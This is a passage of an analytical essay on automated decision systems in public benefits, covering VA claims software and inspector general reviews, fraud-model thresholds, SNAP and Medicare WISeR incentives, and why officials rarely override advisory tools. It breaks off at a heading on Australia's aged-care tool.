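The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software that usually pays the right people but produces poor explanations of its decisions. When a veteran's death is linked to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents may receive a monthly payment called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation. The software grants some of these claims with no official involved, even though Congress said in 2022 that automation of veterans' claims "should not be end-to-end". The VA Office of Inspector General tested the system in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026).

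The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data and applies rules that VA's pension staff devised and its IT office coded. If the claim meets the rules, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces the letter. If it does not, an employee takes over, so the software never refuses a claim. This is a sensible precaution that Michigan and Australia lacked.

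The inspector general's team examined 160 claims that the software had granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Half involved high blood pressure, because early checks had suggested that errors were more likely in those claims. The team weighted the results to estimate how common each fault was among all of the roughly 8,100 grants.

| Fault | Claims in the sample of 160 | Estimate for about 8,100 grants |
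|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the full written explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter did not list the evidence properly | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

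So at least 8,000 of the grants had some legal or procedural deficiency. In most of them, the evidence still supported the grant, so the software had reached the right outcome but documented it badly.

Wrong payments were much rarer. The inspector general conservatively estimated that they made up at least 2 percent of decisions and totaled at least $2.7 million over the year, counting both underpayments and overpayments. The central estimates were 418 decisions, about 5 percent, and $6.7 million, but they rest on nine claims and could be far off. Even 5 percent is well below the one in six food-stamp refusals that were inaccurate, but the comparison favors the software, which decides only the claims that fit its rules and leaves the difficult ones to staff.

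Some of the wrong payments were made because the software failed to check whether the claimant was eligible, or because the start date was wrong. Others went to families whose relative had died of something unrelated to service. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes a 2023 claim for which the system approved $22,692 within two days. It had apparently treated hypertension and pulmonary hypertension as the same illness, probably because the wording on the two records was similar. They are different conditions, and linking them would have required a medical opinion.

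The decision letter matters even to a widow whose claim has been granted. Federal law requires VA to summarise the evidence and state any findings in her favour, and those findings bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear error. They might include that she was the veteran's spouse or that his service caused his death, and she will want them in writing if VA later questions her payments. The automated letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred her to a general list of the legal criteria. Most decisions named only the death certificate as evidence. The letters also left out the dates VA received her documents, which makes it harder for her to tell whether her payments started on the right day.

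VA had known about part of this since April 2020, when one of its analysts reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The pension service closed the report that month without acting, on the ground that the letter would mention the application. The inspector general found the fault in all 160 decisions, so anyone who compared almost any of them with the legal requirements could have found it. The team also looked at 20 newer decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

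Staff reviewed the quality of automated decisions, but with a weaker checklist than the one for human decisions. They checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim, but not whether the letter contained what the law required. The review tested whether the program did what its designers intended, so it would miss a mistake in the design.

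VA answered that the checklists should never be identical, because the one for manual claims is meant to catch differences between employees, which do not arise with software. This is partly right, since there is little point in checking the same template 8,000 times. But using one template for so many claims is a reason to check it very carefully once against the statute, and VA had not done so. The department agreed to revise the checklist.

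It objected more strongly to the main finding. In its formal response in March 2026, it said that automated death decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and that only procedural guidance needed attention. It argued that the regulations set no minimum number of favourable findings and do not say whether these belong in the decision or the letter. This argument fails because the findings appeared in neither place. A list of legal criteria is not a finding about an individual, as pension staff had agreed with the inspector general in May 2025.

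VA also criticised the sampling, saying the report did not explain how the VA Office of Inspector General had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The Office replied that it had drawn no such conclusion and had sampled more of those claims only to test an early suspicion.

A better objection would have been that the inspector general did not run the same tests on a sample of human decisions. The full written explanation was missing from nearly every automated decision, but pension staff said it was often missing from manual ones too, and VA dropped the requirement for both in March 2025. The order of items on an internal summary sheet matters little to a bereaved family. The review shows convincingly that the automated letters fell short of the law, but not whether an employee's letters would have been better.

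### Which legal rules survive in code

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Citron uses this distinction to help agencies decide what to automate, and it is a good starting point because a number is easier to code than a word like "reasonably". But Robodebt failed even though it automated a rule, the fortnightly income test, which is full of exact figures. It failed because the department's data did not measure income by fortnight.

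A legal rule is most likely to survive translation into code if it depends on a fact that someone has already established and recorded in the statute's own terms. American schools can enrol children for free lunches by matching their names with those of families who already receive certain benefits. Someone has already assessed those families' circumstances, so the software only has to find the right child. VA's survivors' benefit has a similar route for families of veterans whom VA had already rated 100 percent disabled. VA says it has granted these claims automatically from start to finish since 2014. The inspector general's review excluded them, so there is no error rate to compare, but the software at least has a rating to look up. It cannot determine whether an illness caused a death by matching similar words on two forms.

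Complicated rules can also be turned into code. A computer can easily apply exceptions to exceptions, which people find tedious, provided that the team codes all of them and the agency holds the data for each. The food-stamp limit is probably better suited to software than its length suggests, at least for the exceptions that depend on age or on having children. An exception for people too ill to work would need a doctor's certificate or an official's judgment.

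Rule-based programs handle intent, causation and the weighing of evidence poorly. VA, for example, must decide in the claimant's favour when the evidence on both sides is equally persuasive. A programmer could write that rule in one line, but the program cannot determine whether the evidence is equally persuasive. Agencies are usually tempted to substitute something the database does contain, as Michigan did when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as dishonesty.

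An agency can still automate part of such a rule if the program decides the clear cases and refers the rest to staff. Much then depends on what the program does when it lacks information. At the VA, a claim with a missing record went to an employee, while in Michigan a missing record could lead to a finding of fraud. The same code might be acceptable for granting a benefit but unacceptable for taking one away.

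The duty to give reasons should also survive automation, at least for simpler rules. Before VA's software grants a claim, it is supposed to establish that the veteran served, that the death was connected with that service and that the claimant is eligible. The letters left out these favourable findings, but VA planned to add them, along with the dates of the evidence, by the end of October 2026.

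## Machine-learning models: from past cases to scores and drafts

Unlike VA's software, a machine-learning model has no written rule that a lawyer could compare with the statute. Engineers fit it to several years of old case files, and it then gives each new case a score. People still decide which past outcomes it learns to predict, how to measure its mistakes, and how high a score must be before staff act on it. These decisions rarely look like policy, but they can affect who gets paid as much as an amendment to the law would.

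### Old decisions as the answer key

A model learns to predict outcomes, which engineers call labels. For disability claims, the obvious label is whether the agency granted the claim, since the agency already has that answer for every old file. But a model trained on this label learns to predict what officials would decide, including their mistakes.

Random errors in past decisions do less damage to a model than consistent ones. If a tired examiner misreads a date, nothing in the file predicts the mistake, and such mistakes mostly average out over thousands of cases. But suppose examiners should grant 65 percent of claims based on a type of chronic pain that scans can't detect, and grant only 45 percent because they distrust the diagnosis. The diagnosis then predicts refusal, so a model trained on these decisions will use it.

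The model may even make the habit worse. If the files contain little else that separates good claims from bad, and the tool recommends whichever outcome was more common, it will recommend refusing all of these claims, whereas the examiners granted 45 percent of them. Testing the model on other old files would not expose the problem.

Another difficulty with fraud models is that an agency knows the answer only for claims it has investigated. Suppose an agency has 10,000 disabled claimants and 10,000 others, with mistakes in 5 percent of each group's claims. It has reviewed 2,000 of the disabled claimants and found 100 mistakes, and reviewed 500 of the others and found 25. If its engineers treat every unreviewed claim as correct, disabled claimants will look four times as risky, only because staff checked them four times as often. The model then sends more of them for review, and the results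 become the next set of training labels.

An agency can avoid this by also reviewing some claims at random. These reviews cost money, and most will find nothing wrong, so managers may be tempted to drop them. Without them, though, nobody can tell whether a group's claims contain more errors or are only reviewed more often.

### What 6,500 flags contain

Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. A model catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Only about a quarter of its 6,500 flags are correct, because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones.

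Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This model classifies 94.7 percent of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 percent correctly and catch no fraud.

The agency can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, the score above which a claim counts as suspicious. The second column below assumes that a higher threshold catches 60 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claims.

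| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 55% |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 400 | 800 |

Which threshold is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a missed fraud costs the agency $5,000, the lower threshold saves $2 million by catching 400 more. It also produces 3,920 more wrong flags, which cost $980,000 if each wastes $250 of staff time. The lower threshold therefore looks better, with a net saving of $1.02 million.

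But suppose the agency stops payments during a review, which causes $750 of harm to an honest claimant who falls behind on her rent. Each wrong flag then costs $1,000, so the extra wrong flags at the lower threshold cost $3.92 million, and the higher threshold costs less overall. If a wrong flag costs F and a missed fraud costs M, it makes sense to flag a claim when its probability of fraud exceeds F/(F+M). That threshold is about 5 percent if F includes only the agency's own costs, and about 17 percent if it also includes the claimant's losses.

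A statute that requires an agency to prevent fraud doesn't usually specify whether the agency must also consider the claimant's rent, so whoever sets the threshold decides. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) compares six state and county systems and argues that the decisive design choice is who bears the consequences of an error. Claimants bore them when Michigan's unemployment system was wrong, whereas Los Angeles County bears them when its homelessness-prevention model is wrong. Six cases can't establish a general law, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

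The formula also needs correct probabilities, which are harder to get than a correct ranking. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a Social Security model that estimated each pending case's chance of an award. It marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, while officials fully granted only 2.5 to 3 percent of cases on average. If the agency had used the model to grant benefits, it would have made far too many awards. The agency still found the model useful for moving promising cases up the queue, which requires only that the strongest cases rank near the top.

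Social Security also withheld the scores from adjudicators to avoid influencing them. An agency can do this when a score only changes the order of work, but it is much harder when the score is the reason someone is looking at the case.

### Selecting cases: Universal Credit and Canadian visas

Britain is trialling a model that chooses which Universal Credit claims staff will review. A spokesperson for the Department for Work and Pensions told IBTimes UK that such reviews had already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. The department owes it to taxpayers to look for errors. But if it judged the new model by money saved, finding people it underpays would not count as success. A claim with a 10 percent chance of recovering £10,000 would rank above one where the claimant is almost certainly owed £200.

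The Administrative Fairness Lab found that 21 percent of reviews find an error, which is close to the quarter in the example above, although its figure covers payment errors of all kinds and not only fraud. Whether 21 percent is good depends on how many errors a random selection of claims would contain. The reviews would be well targeted if 5 percent of randomly selected claims contained an error, but barely better than random selection if 20 percent did.

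The Lab also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. This could come from lopsided labels like those described above, or from real differences, since a disabled person's claim may involve more rules and so more chances for a mistake. Reviewing claims at random would help to distinguish between these explanations. The department keeps some selection criteria secret, which is reasonable where fraudsters could use them to avoid detection, but it could publish error rates by group without helping anyone evade the model.

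Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications by risk before an officer handles them. The model is separate from Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that summarises files and that immigration lawyers have criticised for encouraging generic refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official assessment of the sorting model with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

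The assessment is a questionnaire that Canada requires for automated decision systems. Officials answer questions such as whether the system affects access to rights or uses sensitive data. The weighted answers add up to an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. Das and colleagues found that this process did not adequately capture the effects of waiting. An applicant in the slow queue may miss a funeral or the start of a university term, and an eventual approval won't undo that. Applicants also couldn't tell how decisions were made, so they compared cases and guessed. People with troubled applications probably post more than people whose visas came quickly, so Reddit posts can't show how common these experiences are.

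### Checking a draft: Insight

Social Security's Insight tool has an easier task than either of these models. It checks the text of a disability decision and alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible flaw. Hearing office staff run it on a draft before the judge issues it, and Appeals Council staff run it on decisions under review.

Insight extracts the findings from the text, retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's databases, and then applies a mixture of written rules and machine learning. For example, some disability regulations apply only to people of a certain age. If a draft cites one, the tool can check the age requirement against the claimant's date of birth. This check can't reproduce earlier officials' habits, because a date of birth doesn't depend on their opinions.

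Other checks do rely on labels. Glaze and colleagues report that the agency had legal experts label the data, which is much slower than copying the grant or denial from a database and works only if the experts agree on what a flaw is. The Appeals Council had spent years on that problem before Insight existed, and had mapped about 2,000 types of decision that its policy allowed. Disability decisions also follow a fixed sequence of five steps, which makes them unusually easy for software to read.

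The agency first released Insight to volunteers in early 2017. It found that the tool did not slow them down, and most of those who answered a survey thought its alerts were accurate. Later internal studies associated its use with better drafts and faster work. However, volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues to begin with, and Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy had been limited.

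Insight also doesn't show staff how to fix a flaw, and it can't determine whether the claimant is disabled. A judge who misjudges a warehouse worker's spinal pain but writes the decision in perfect form might get no alert.

### Reading food-stamp applications

American states are buying tools that look for mistakes in food-stamp cases. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with written rules to find possible errors before staff approve a case. David Knezek, a senior official in the state's health department, told legislators that it helps employees go through cases line by line, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives possible errors a risk score, which makes it more like the British model than like a tool that reads case files.

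Software that can read text could help caseworkers catch errors. A payslip may show a pay rise that is missing from the application form, and a caseworker with 40 other files may miss it. The software could catch it before the state pays too much, and save the household from having to repay the money later. It could also find that the state was about to pay too little.

States have a strong financial reason to want such tools. Under a law that President Trump signed, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that 35 states could have to contribute, based on the 2025 figures.

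The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful refusals. Suppose the software flags a waitress whose tips vary from week to week. The caseworker could telephone her employer and work out the right amount, or ask for more documents and close the case when they don't arrive. Both remove a possible payment error from the state's rate, but closing the case takes less time. If a state fits or judges its model by this rate, wrongful refusals won't count as errors.

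The early results are hard to interpret. Michigan reported that 17,500 reviews in three months identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 a case. Knezek called this "a massive improvement". SAS reported that its software helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments, and the state says the software has caused no wrongful denials or delays. None of these figures shows how often a flag was wrong, and Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed that rate for MiCARA. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

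### Medicare's WISeR programme: paying for refusals

The incentive is more direct in WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began asking doctors in six states to seek approval before providing certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor may skip this step, but then faces a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies, one for each state, carry out the reviews and may use AI. Their software alone can approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal.

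CMS had reasons to try this. Medicare normally pays doctors for each procedure, so they can profit from unnecessary ones. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments in the trial, rose by nearly 700 percent over two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

The companies earn money when Medicare doesn't pay. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation starts with the average cost of the treatment in that region. CMS then subtracts a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, gives the company a share of the rest, and adjusts this for quality. The share is up to 20 percent according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, and up to 25 percent according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*,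 from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

If an injection costs $1,000, the discount is 3 percent and the company's share is 20 percent, the company earns $194 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. According to the newsletter, CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS answers critics in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It requires a clinician to review refusals, audits the companies' decisions and can expel companies that are often wrong. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as she likes, at the company's expense, and the company is paid only once however many times it refuses. If the patient wins an appeal, the company loses its payment.

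These safeguards are real, but several work only if someone keeps pursuing the request. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington State with severe back pain, waited three weeks for a refusal and another four for the approval that reversed it. Under CMS's rules, the company should have earned nothing from that refusal, but it could have kept its fee if he had given up. The incentive to refuse a doubtful request therefore depends on how often patients and their doctors give up, which may be quite often when patients are in severe pain or clinics are busy.

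Audits should catch wrongful refusals that nobody challenges. But *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. On the injection, the largest cut costs the company about $19. Ignoring running costs, the company could offset that cut by increasing its lasting refusals by about 11 percent. Expulsion is probably the stronger deterrent, if CMS is willing to use it.

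CMS intervened early, writing to four of the six companies between January and March about problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of refusals, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. A high refusal rate could be justified if many of the requests broke Medicare's rules.

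Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready. This protected patients from an untested system, but the company gave up its fees and nobody was checking for waste.

The trial has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other treatments by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS's payment formula doesn't distinguish between the two, because avoiding a necessary injection saves the same amount as avoiding an unnecessary one.

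As CMS says, WISeR doesn't formally change what Medicare covers, but rewarding refusals changes how a reviewer is likely to treat a borderline case. According to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, the Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. That would have given legislators a chance to object to the payment terms before the first refusal.

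### How accurate are language models at this work?

There is very little public evidence on how often language models make mistakes when handling claims. The models have become very capable, but general test results don't show how often one misses a line on a blurred payslip or misapplies a state's rule on irregular income. The Colorado trial of a tool that drafts questions for claimants gives no error rate for the model itself.

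Agencies may have better figures than they publish. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the WISeR companies' software for accuracy, bias and hallucinations (statements a language model makes up). EFF's list of the main records released includes a guide to how CMS audits the companies, but no test or audit results. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates have similarly complained that states have shown little evidence of safeguards.

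A state could test the software fairly easily by taking 1,000 food-stamp files at random and having experienced caseworkers decide each one without seeing the software's output. If one file in ten contained an error, the sample would include about 100 errors, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20 percent to within about 8 percentage points. The 900 correct files would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. The state would need a larger sample to compare English speakers with everyone else, but reviewing even a few thousand files would cost little compared with the $4 million that Florida's legislators have approved for their own error-finding software.

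## How an advisory tool comes to decide cases

Agencies often answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing out that an official still makes the decision. VA says this about its claims software, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says it about Universal Credit reviews. But an official who is free to disagree with a tool may not think it's worth the effort. The tool's answer then becomes the decision in most cases, including some she would have decided differently if she hadn't seen it first.

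Cuéllar's example was the software that VA introduced in 2012 to rate disabilities. A VA employee called a rater enters a veteran's symptoms, and the software calculates a rating from 0 to 100 percent, which largely determines the monthly payment. The rater can override the result with her own. In 2014, raters did so in fewer than 2 percent of 1.4 million decisions, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Bailey cites.

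### The answer already on the screen

*Automated System Often Unjustly Boosts Veterans' Disability Benefits* (Huang, 2015), a newspaper article, cites current and former VA employees who said the software relied almost entirely on the symptoms veterans reported, even if other evidence contradicted them. In a passage of the article quoted by the blogger Greenspun, a psychologist who examined veterans for VA said she had to tick every symptom a veteran mentioned, whatever she observed herself.

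Krause's *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly* reproduces the article's account of an experiment by one rater, Mark Adams. Adams picked a mental-health case at random, entered only the reported symptoms, and got a rating of 70 percent in under three minutes. He then started again and spent an hour adding five pieces of written evidence, including treatment records that didn't support symptoms that severe. The software again gave 70 percent, though Adams thought a human rater would have given 30 percent.

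This was one case, and the 30 percent was Adams's own estimate. Krause, who writes for veterans, thinks raters were too harsh before they had the software. The experiment doesn't show which rating was right, but it suggests that the written evidence didn't affect the calculation. A rater who thought the evidence mattered would have had to override the result.

A default answer influences raters most in doubtful cases. A rater who is torn between 30 and 70 percent on a blank form has to think until she can defend one of them. If the software has already filled in 70, she needs a reason to change it, and 70 stands if she can't decide. This can happen even if she doesn't particularly trust the software, so it differs from automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments. Ratings that are too high are also rarely reviewed, because few veterans appeal them.

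A summary of the evidence can also come to decide cases. In December 2021, VA introduced software that collected blood-pressure readings and other records into a sheet for raters. According to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, the inspector general found 37 percent of a first batch of 30 sheets deficient, and 57 percent of a second batch.

The sheets contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27 percent of high blood pressure claims, according to the same 2023 article. Raters formally made all of those decisions, but a rater who reasons correctly from an incomplete sheet can still reach the wrong rating.

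### What it costs to disagree

Overriding the software takes longer than accepting its answer. In the hour that Adams spent on one veteran's full file, he could have run the quick version about 20 times. In the current system at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that pays benefits, a rater who changes a calculated rating must also choose a reason from a list and write an explanation, according to VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). Asking for reasons is sensible, but a rater who accepts a doubtful result doesn't have to give any.

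In 2014 the system also flagged overrides and sent them to VA's central office. VA officials said this helped them find defects and training needs, which makes sense, since a result that hundreds of raters reject is probably wrong. But the system sent no such alert when a rater accepted a bad result. Bailey adds that managers who wanted faster approvals pressed raters to accept the software's ratings.

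The Wall Street Journal reviewed a claim from a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder who had told his psychologist that he could work but preferred not to. The software rated the veteran 70 percent disabled. The rater overrode that rating and denied the claim, and then received an "error call", a mark against his work. The rater may well have been wrong, because a remark about preferring not to work doesn't show how ill someone is. His colleagues could still have concluded that it was safer to agree with the software.

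Production targets make it harder for raters to spend the extra time. A hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2014) dealt with VA's goals of finishing claims within 125 days and getting 98 percent of them right. Veterans had good reason to want faster decisions, and the average wait fell by 67 percent in two years, to 94 days, according to Healthcare Dive. But a rater who spends an hour on one override has less time for everyone else's claims. The accuracy goal should encourage raters to take that time, but if reviewers treat the software's answer as the correct one, agreeing with it is the easiest way to reach 98 percent.

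Newer tools can create the same pressure. A former rater told The War Horse that VA's Automated Decision Support let him process more claims, but that he often had to find evidence it had missed. If managers raise the target to match the faster pace, raters lose the time they need to look for missed evidence.

### A simple model of overriding

Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong, b what she gains by correcting an error, and c what an override costs her in time, explanation and scrutiny. She overrides when:

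p × b > c

If b is 10 and c is 4, she overrides only when she thinks the tool is more than 40 percent likely to be wrong. If she puts the chance at 30 percent, her expected gain is 3, which is less than c, so she accepts the recommendation. If 1,000 recommendations a year look that doubtful, and her estimates are right, 300 wrong decisions go through. The agency's records will show no overrides in those cases, just as they would if the tool had been right every time.

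Each pressure on VA's raters changes one of these numbers. Written explanations, alerts to headquarters and tight targets raise c. An incomplete summary lowers p, because the rater never sees the evidence that would have made her doubt the result. b may be small if she never learns what happened to the veteran.

The claimant's loss affects the official's choice only as far as the official cares about it. If a wrong decision means a further loss of 30 for the claimant, correcting it is worth 40 in total, and an override is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 percent. When that chance is between 10 and 40 percent, the official has a reason to accept answers that the agency should want her to question.

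An agency could lower c by dropping the explanations and alerts, but then officials might override on a hunch and replace right answers with wrong ones. It would probably do better to check a random sample of accepted answers as well. Suppose that, with these checks, an official who lets an error through loses 5 on average. Correcting an error is now worth 15 to her, and 30 percent of 15 is 4.5, slightly more than c, so she corrects the errors she used to let through.

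Real officials don't do this arithmetic, and a conscientious one may override the tool even if that puts her at some disadvantage. The model also assumes that she already has a view about p, but she has to read the file to form one, and that takes time even if she ends up agreeing with the tool.

### What a low override rate can't tell you

VA's override rate of under 2 percent does not show that raters had given up thinking or that the software was right 98 percent of the time. The table shows three invented offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20.

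| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides that fix an error | Overrides that create an error | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 2 percent. The staff in Office A catch every error the tool makes, those in Office B miss nine out of ten, and those in Office C would make fewer errors if they never overrode it. To tell the offices apart, someone has to decide a sample of cases afresh, including cases where the official accepted the recommendation.

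A 2 percent override rate across VA's 1.4 million cases in 2014 comes to 28,000 overrides. If the software was wrong in 10 percent of cases, it made 140,000 errors, and raters let at least 112,000 of them through. If it was wrong in 1 percent, it made 14,000 errors, and raters may have caught them all.

Other VA calculators have made mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) found that a calculator for extra payments for severe disabilities did not always produce accurate results. Hersey's *VA's Disability Calculator Produced Wrong Results, Costing Some Vets Thousands of Dollars* reports that some of its errors lowered payments for complex illnesses and injuries, though the findings did not come from the claims of identified veterans.

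Staff can also avoid a tool without overriding it. VA's effective date builder suggests the date from which a veteran's payments should start. The inspector general reported in 2025 that it produced inaccurate dates, but raters overrode it only about 160 times in six months of 2024. They may have accepted many wrong dates. But the tool seems to be optional, so they may also have worked out dates themselves, which would not count as overrides.

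### The May 2026 review of overrides

In May 2026 VA's inspector general published a review of whether raters' overrides were justified. It covered April to September 2024, when staff made about 50,800 overrides of five types. Two types were overrides of the calculators known as the evaluation builder, which produces the disability rating, and the effective date builder. The other three were overrides of warnings. One warning appears when a veteran may qualify for an extra "housebound" payment, and another when a rater orders a medical re-examination that the regulations may not allow. The third is about "pyramiding", which means counting the same symptoms under two diagnoses.

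| Type of override | Estimated number | Sample | What the inspector general concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation builder | 12,600 | 24 | All warranted |
| Effective date builder | 160 | 12 | All warranted |
| Housebound warning | 11,400 | 10 | All warranted |
| Pyramiding warning | 25,900 | 61 | 36% unwarranted or poorly justified |
| Re-examination warning | 660 | 137 | 75% unwarranted or poorly justified |

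For the last two types together, the rate was 37 percent (plus or minus 10 percentage points), or about 9,900 overrides. In about 5,200 of these, the rater should not have overridden the warning. In the other 4,700, the override was right but the written justification was inadequate.

One rater used the same foot pain to support separate ratings for flat feet and for plantar fasciitis, an inflammation of the foot. The rater overrode the software's warning against this, and VA overpaid the veteran by about $3,700. In cases like this, the agency would be better off if raters deferred to the software.

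The inspector general found no unsound overrides of the calculators, but reviewed very few cases. Although all 24 overrides of the evaluation builder in the review were sound, as many as about 12 percent of all such overrides could still be bad. VBA's own check in fiscal year 2025 found only about 64 percent of the evaluation builder overrides it reviewed accurate. At that rate, the chance of drawing 24 sound overrides in a row would be about one in 45,000, so the two reviews must have examined different kinds of case or used different tests. VBA may, for example, have counted a poor justification as an inaccuracy.

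By 2024 VA had also stopped checking overrides routinely. In January 2018 it had told quality teams at its regional offices to review them, give raters feedback and monitor corrections. It dropped the procedure for these reviews in February 2019 and the duty to do them in July 2020. The lists of overrides were awkward to use, partly because they included some that raters had reversed before finishing the case, and most of the overrides were correct anyway. One office still had more than 15,000 awaiting review. Some staff told the inspector general they believed they were overriding correctly because they had heard no complaints.

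In the model, c probably fell when the reviews ended, and a lower c should lead to more overrides, good and bad. The 2024 results fit this but can't confirm it, because VA has no comparable error rate from earlier years. Raters still had to write a justification, although VA had never published guidance on what it should contain. Writing one therefore took time without reliably showing a reviewer why the rater had disagreed.

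The 2014 and 2024 figures also can't show whether raters have become more independent, because they measure different things. The 2014 figure is a share of rating decisions, while the 2024 figure counts actions, and a single decision can involve several. Doubling the six-month total gives about 101,600 overrides a year, more than three times the 2014 maximum, but more than half of those actions were responses to a pyramiding warning, which doesn't recommend a rating. The evaluation builder alone had about 25,000 overrides a year, close to the 2014 maximum, but the review doesn't report how many of its ratings the staff accepted, so nobody can calculate an override rate.

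VA agreed with all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned to publish guidance on justifications by the end of July 2026 and to restore the reviews by the end of the year. The inspector general's summary page lists all five as open. The restored reviews would give raters feedback on their overrides, but they would not catch wrong ratings that raters had accepted.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

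An agency can also remove one of the possible answers from a tool. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone. ICE removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites a study which estimated that the change halved releases.

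Before the change, an officer who released someone could be following the program's advice. Afterwards, the program never recommended release, so the officer would have no recommendation to point to if the person later committed a crime. In the model, releasing someone used to carry no penalty when the program recommended it, and now it always carries a penalty of c.

If the estimate is right, officers still released about half as many people as before, so they could still disagree. The estimate doesn't show whether the earlier releases were wise, and a tougher enforcement policy at the time might explain part of the fall. But ICE made the change by reconfiguring software, and Talbert argues that a change with such large effects may have needed public notice and comment.

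### eCAT and the reasoning that reaches a court

Software can restrict how an official reaches a decision without ruling out any outcome. Examiners who make the first decision on a US disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five legal steps in order, with questions and required fields on each screen. It then uses their answers to produce a standard document explaining the decision, which administrative law judges and federal courts later read.

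This makes an examiner less likely to skip a step, and a judge who reads hundreds of these explanations knows where to look for each finding. The five steps come from a regulation, which eCAT doesn't change.

Talbert, a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, worries about reasoning that the law allows but the software blocks. His example is version 9.0, in which Social Security stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, without changing the regulation itself. That rule covers people who can still do heavy work, and it generally leads to a finding that they are not disabled.

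The example is fairly weak evidence of harm. The word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners had been applying the rule by mistake. If so, the software helped them follow the law and may have prevented some wrongful denials. Talbert gives no figures for how the change affected outcomes.

His general point holds without this example. Suppose an examiner thinks the warehouse worker with the damaged spine qualifies for a lawful reason that the program's screens don't include. She can try to fit it in somewhere, or choose a reason that the program accepts. If she chooses an accepted reason, the document will show a complete argument and no sign that she had considered another. A judge would see no override and no gap, and the worker's lawyer wouldn't know what to ask about.

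### Australia's aged-care tool

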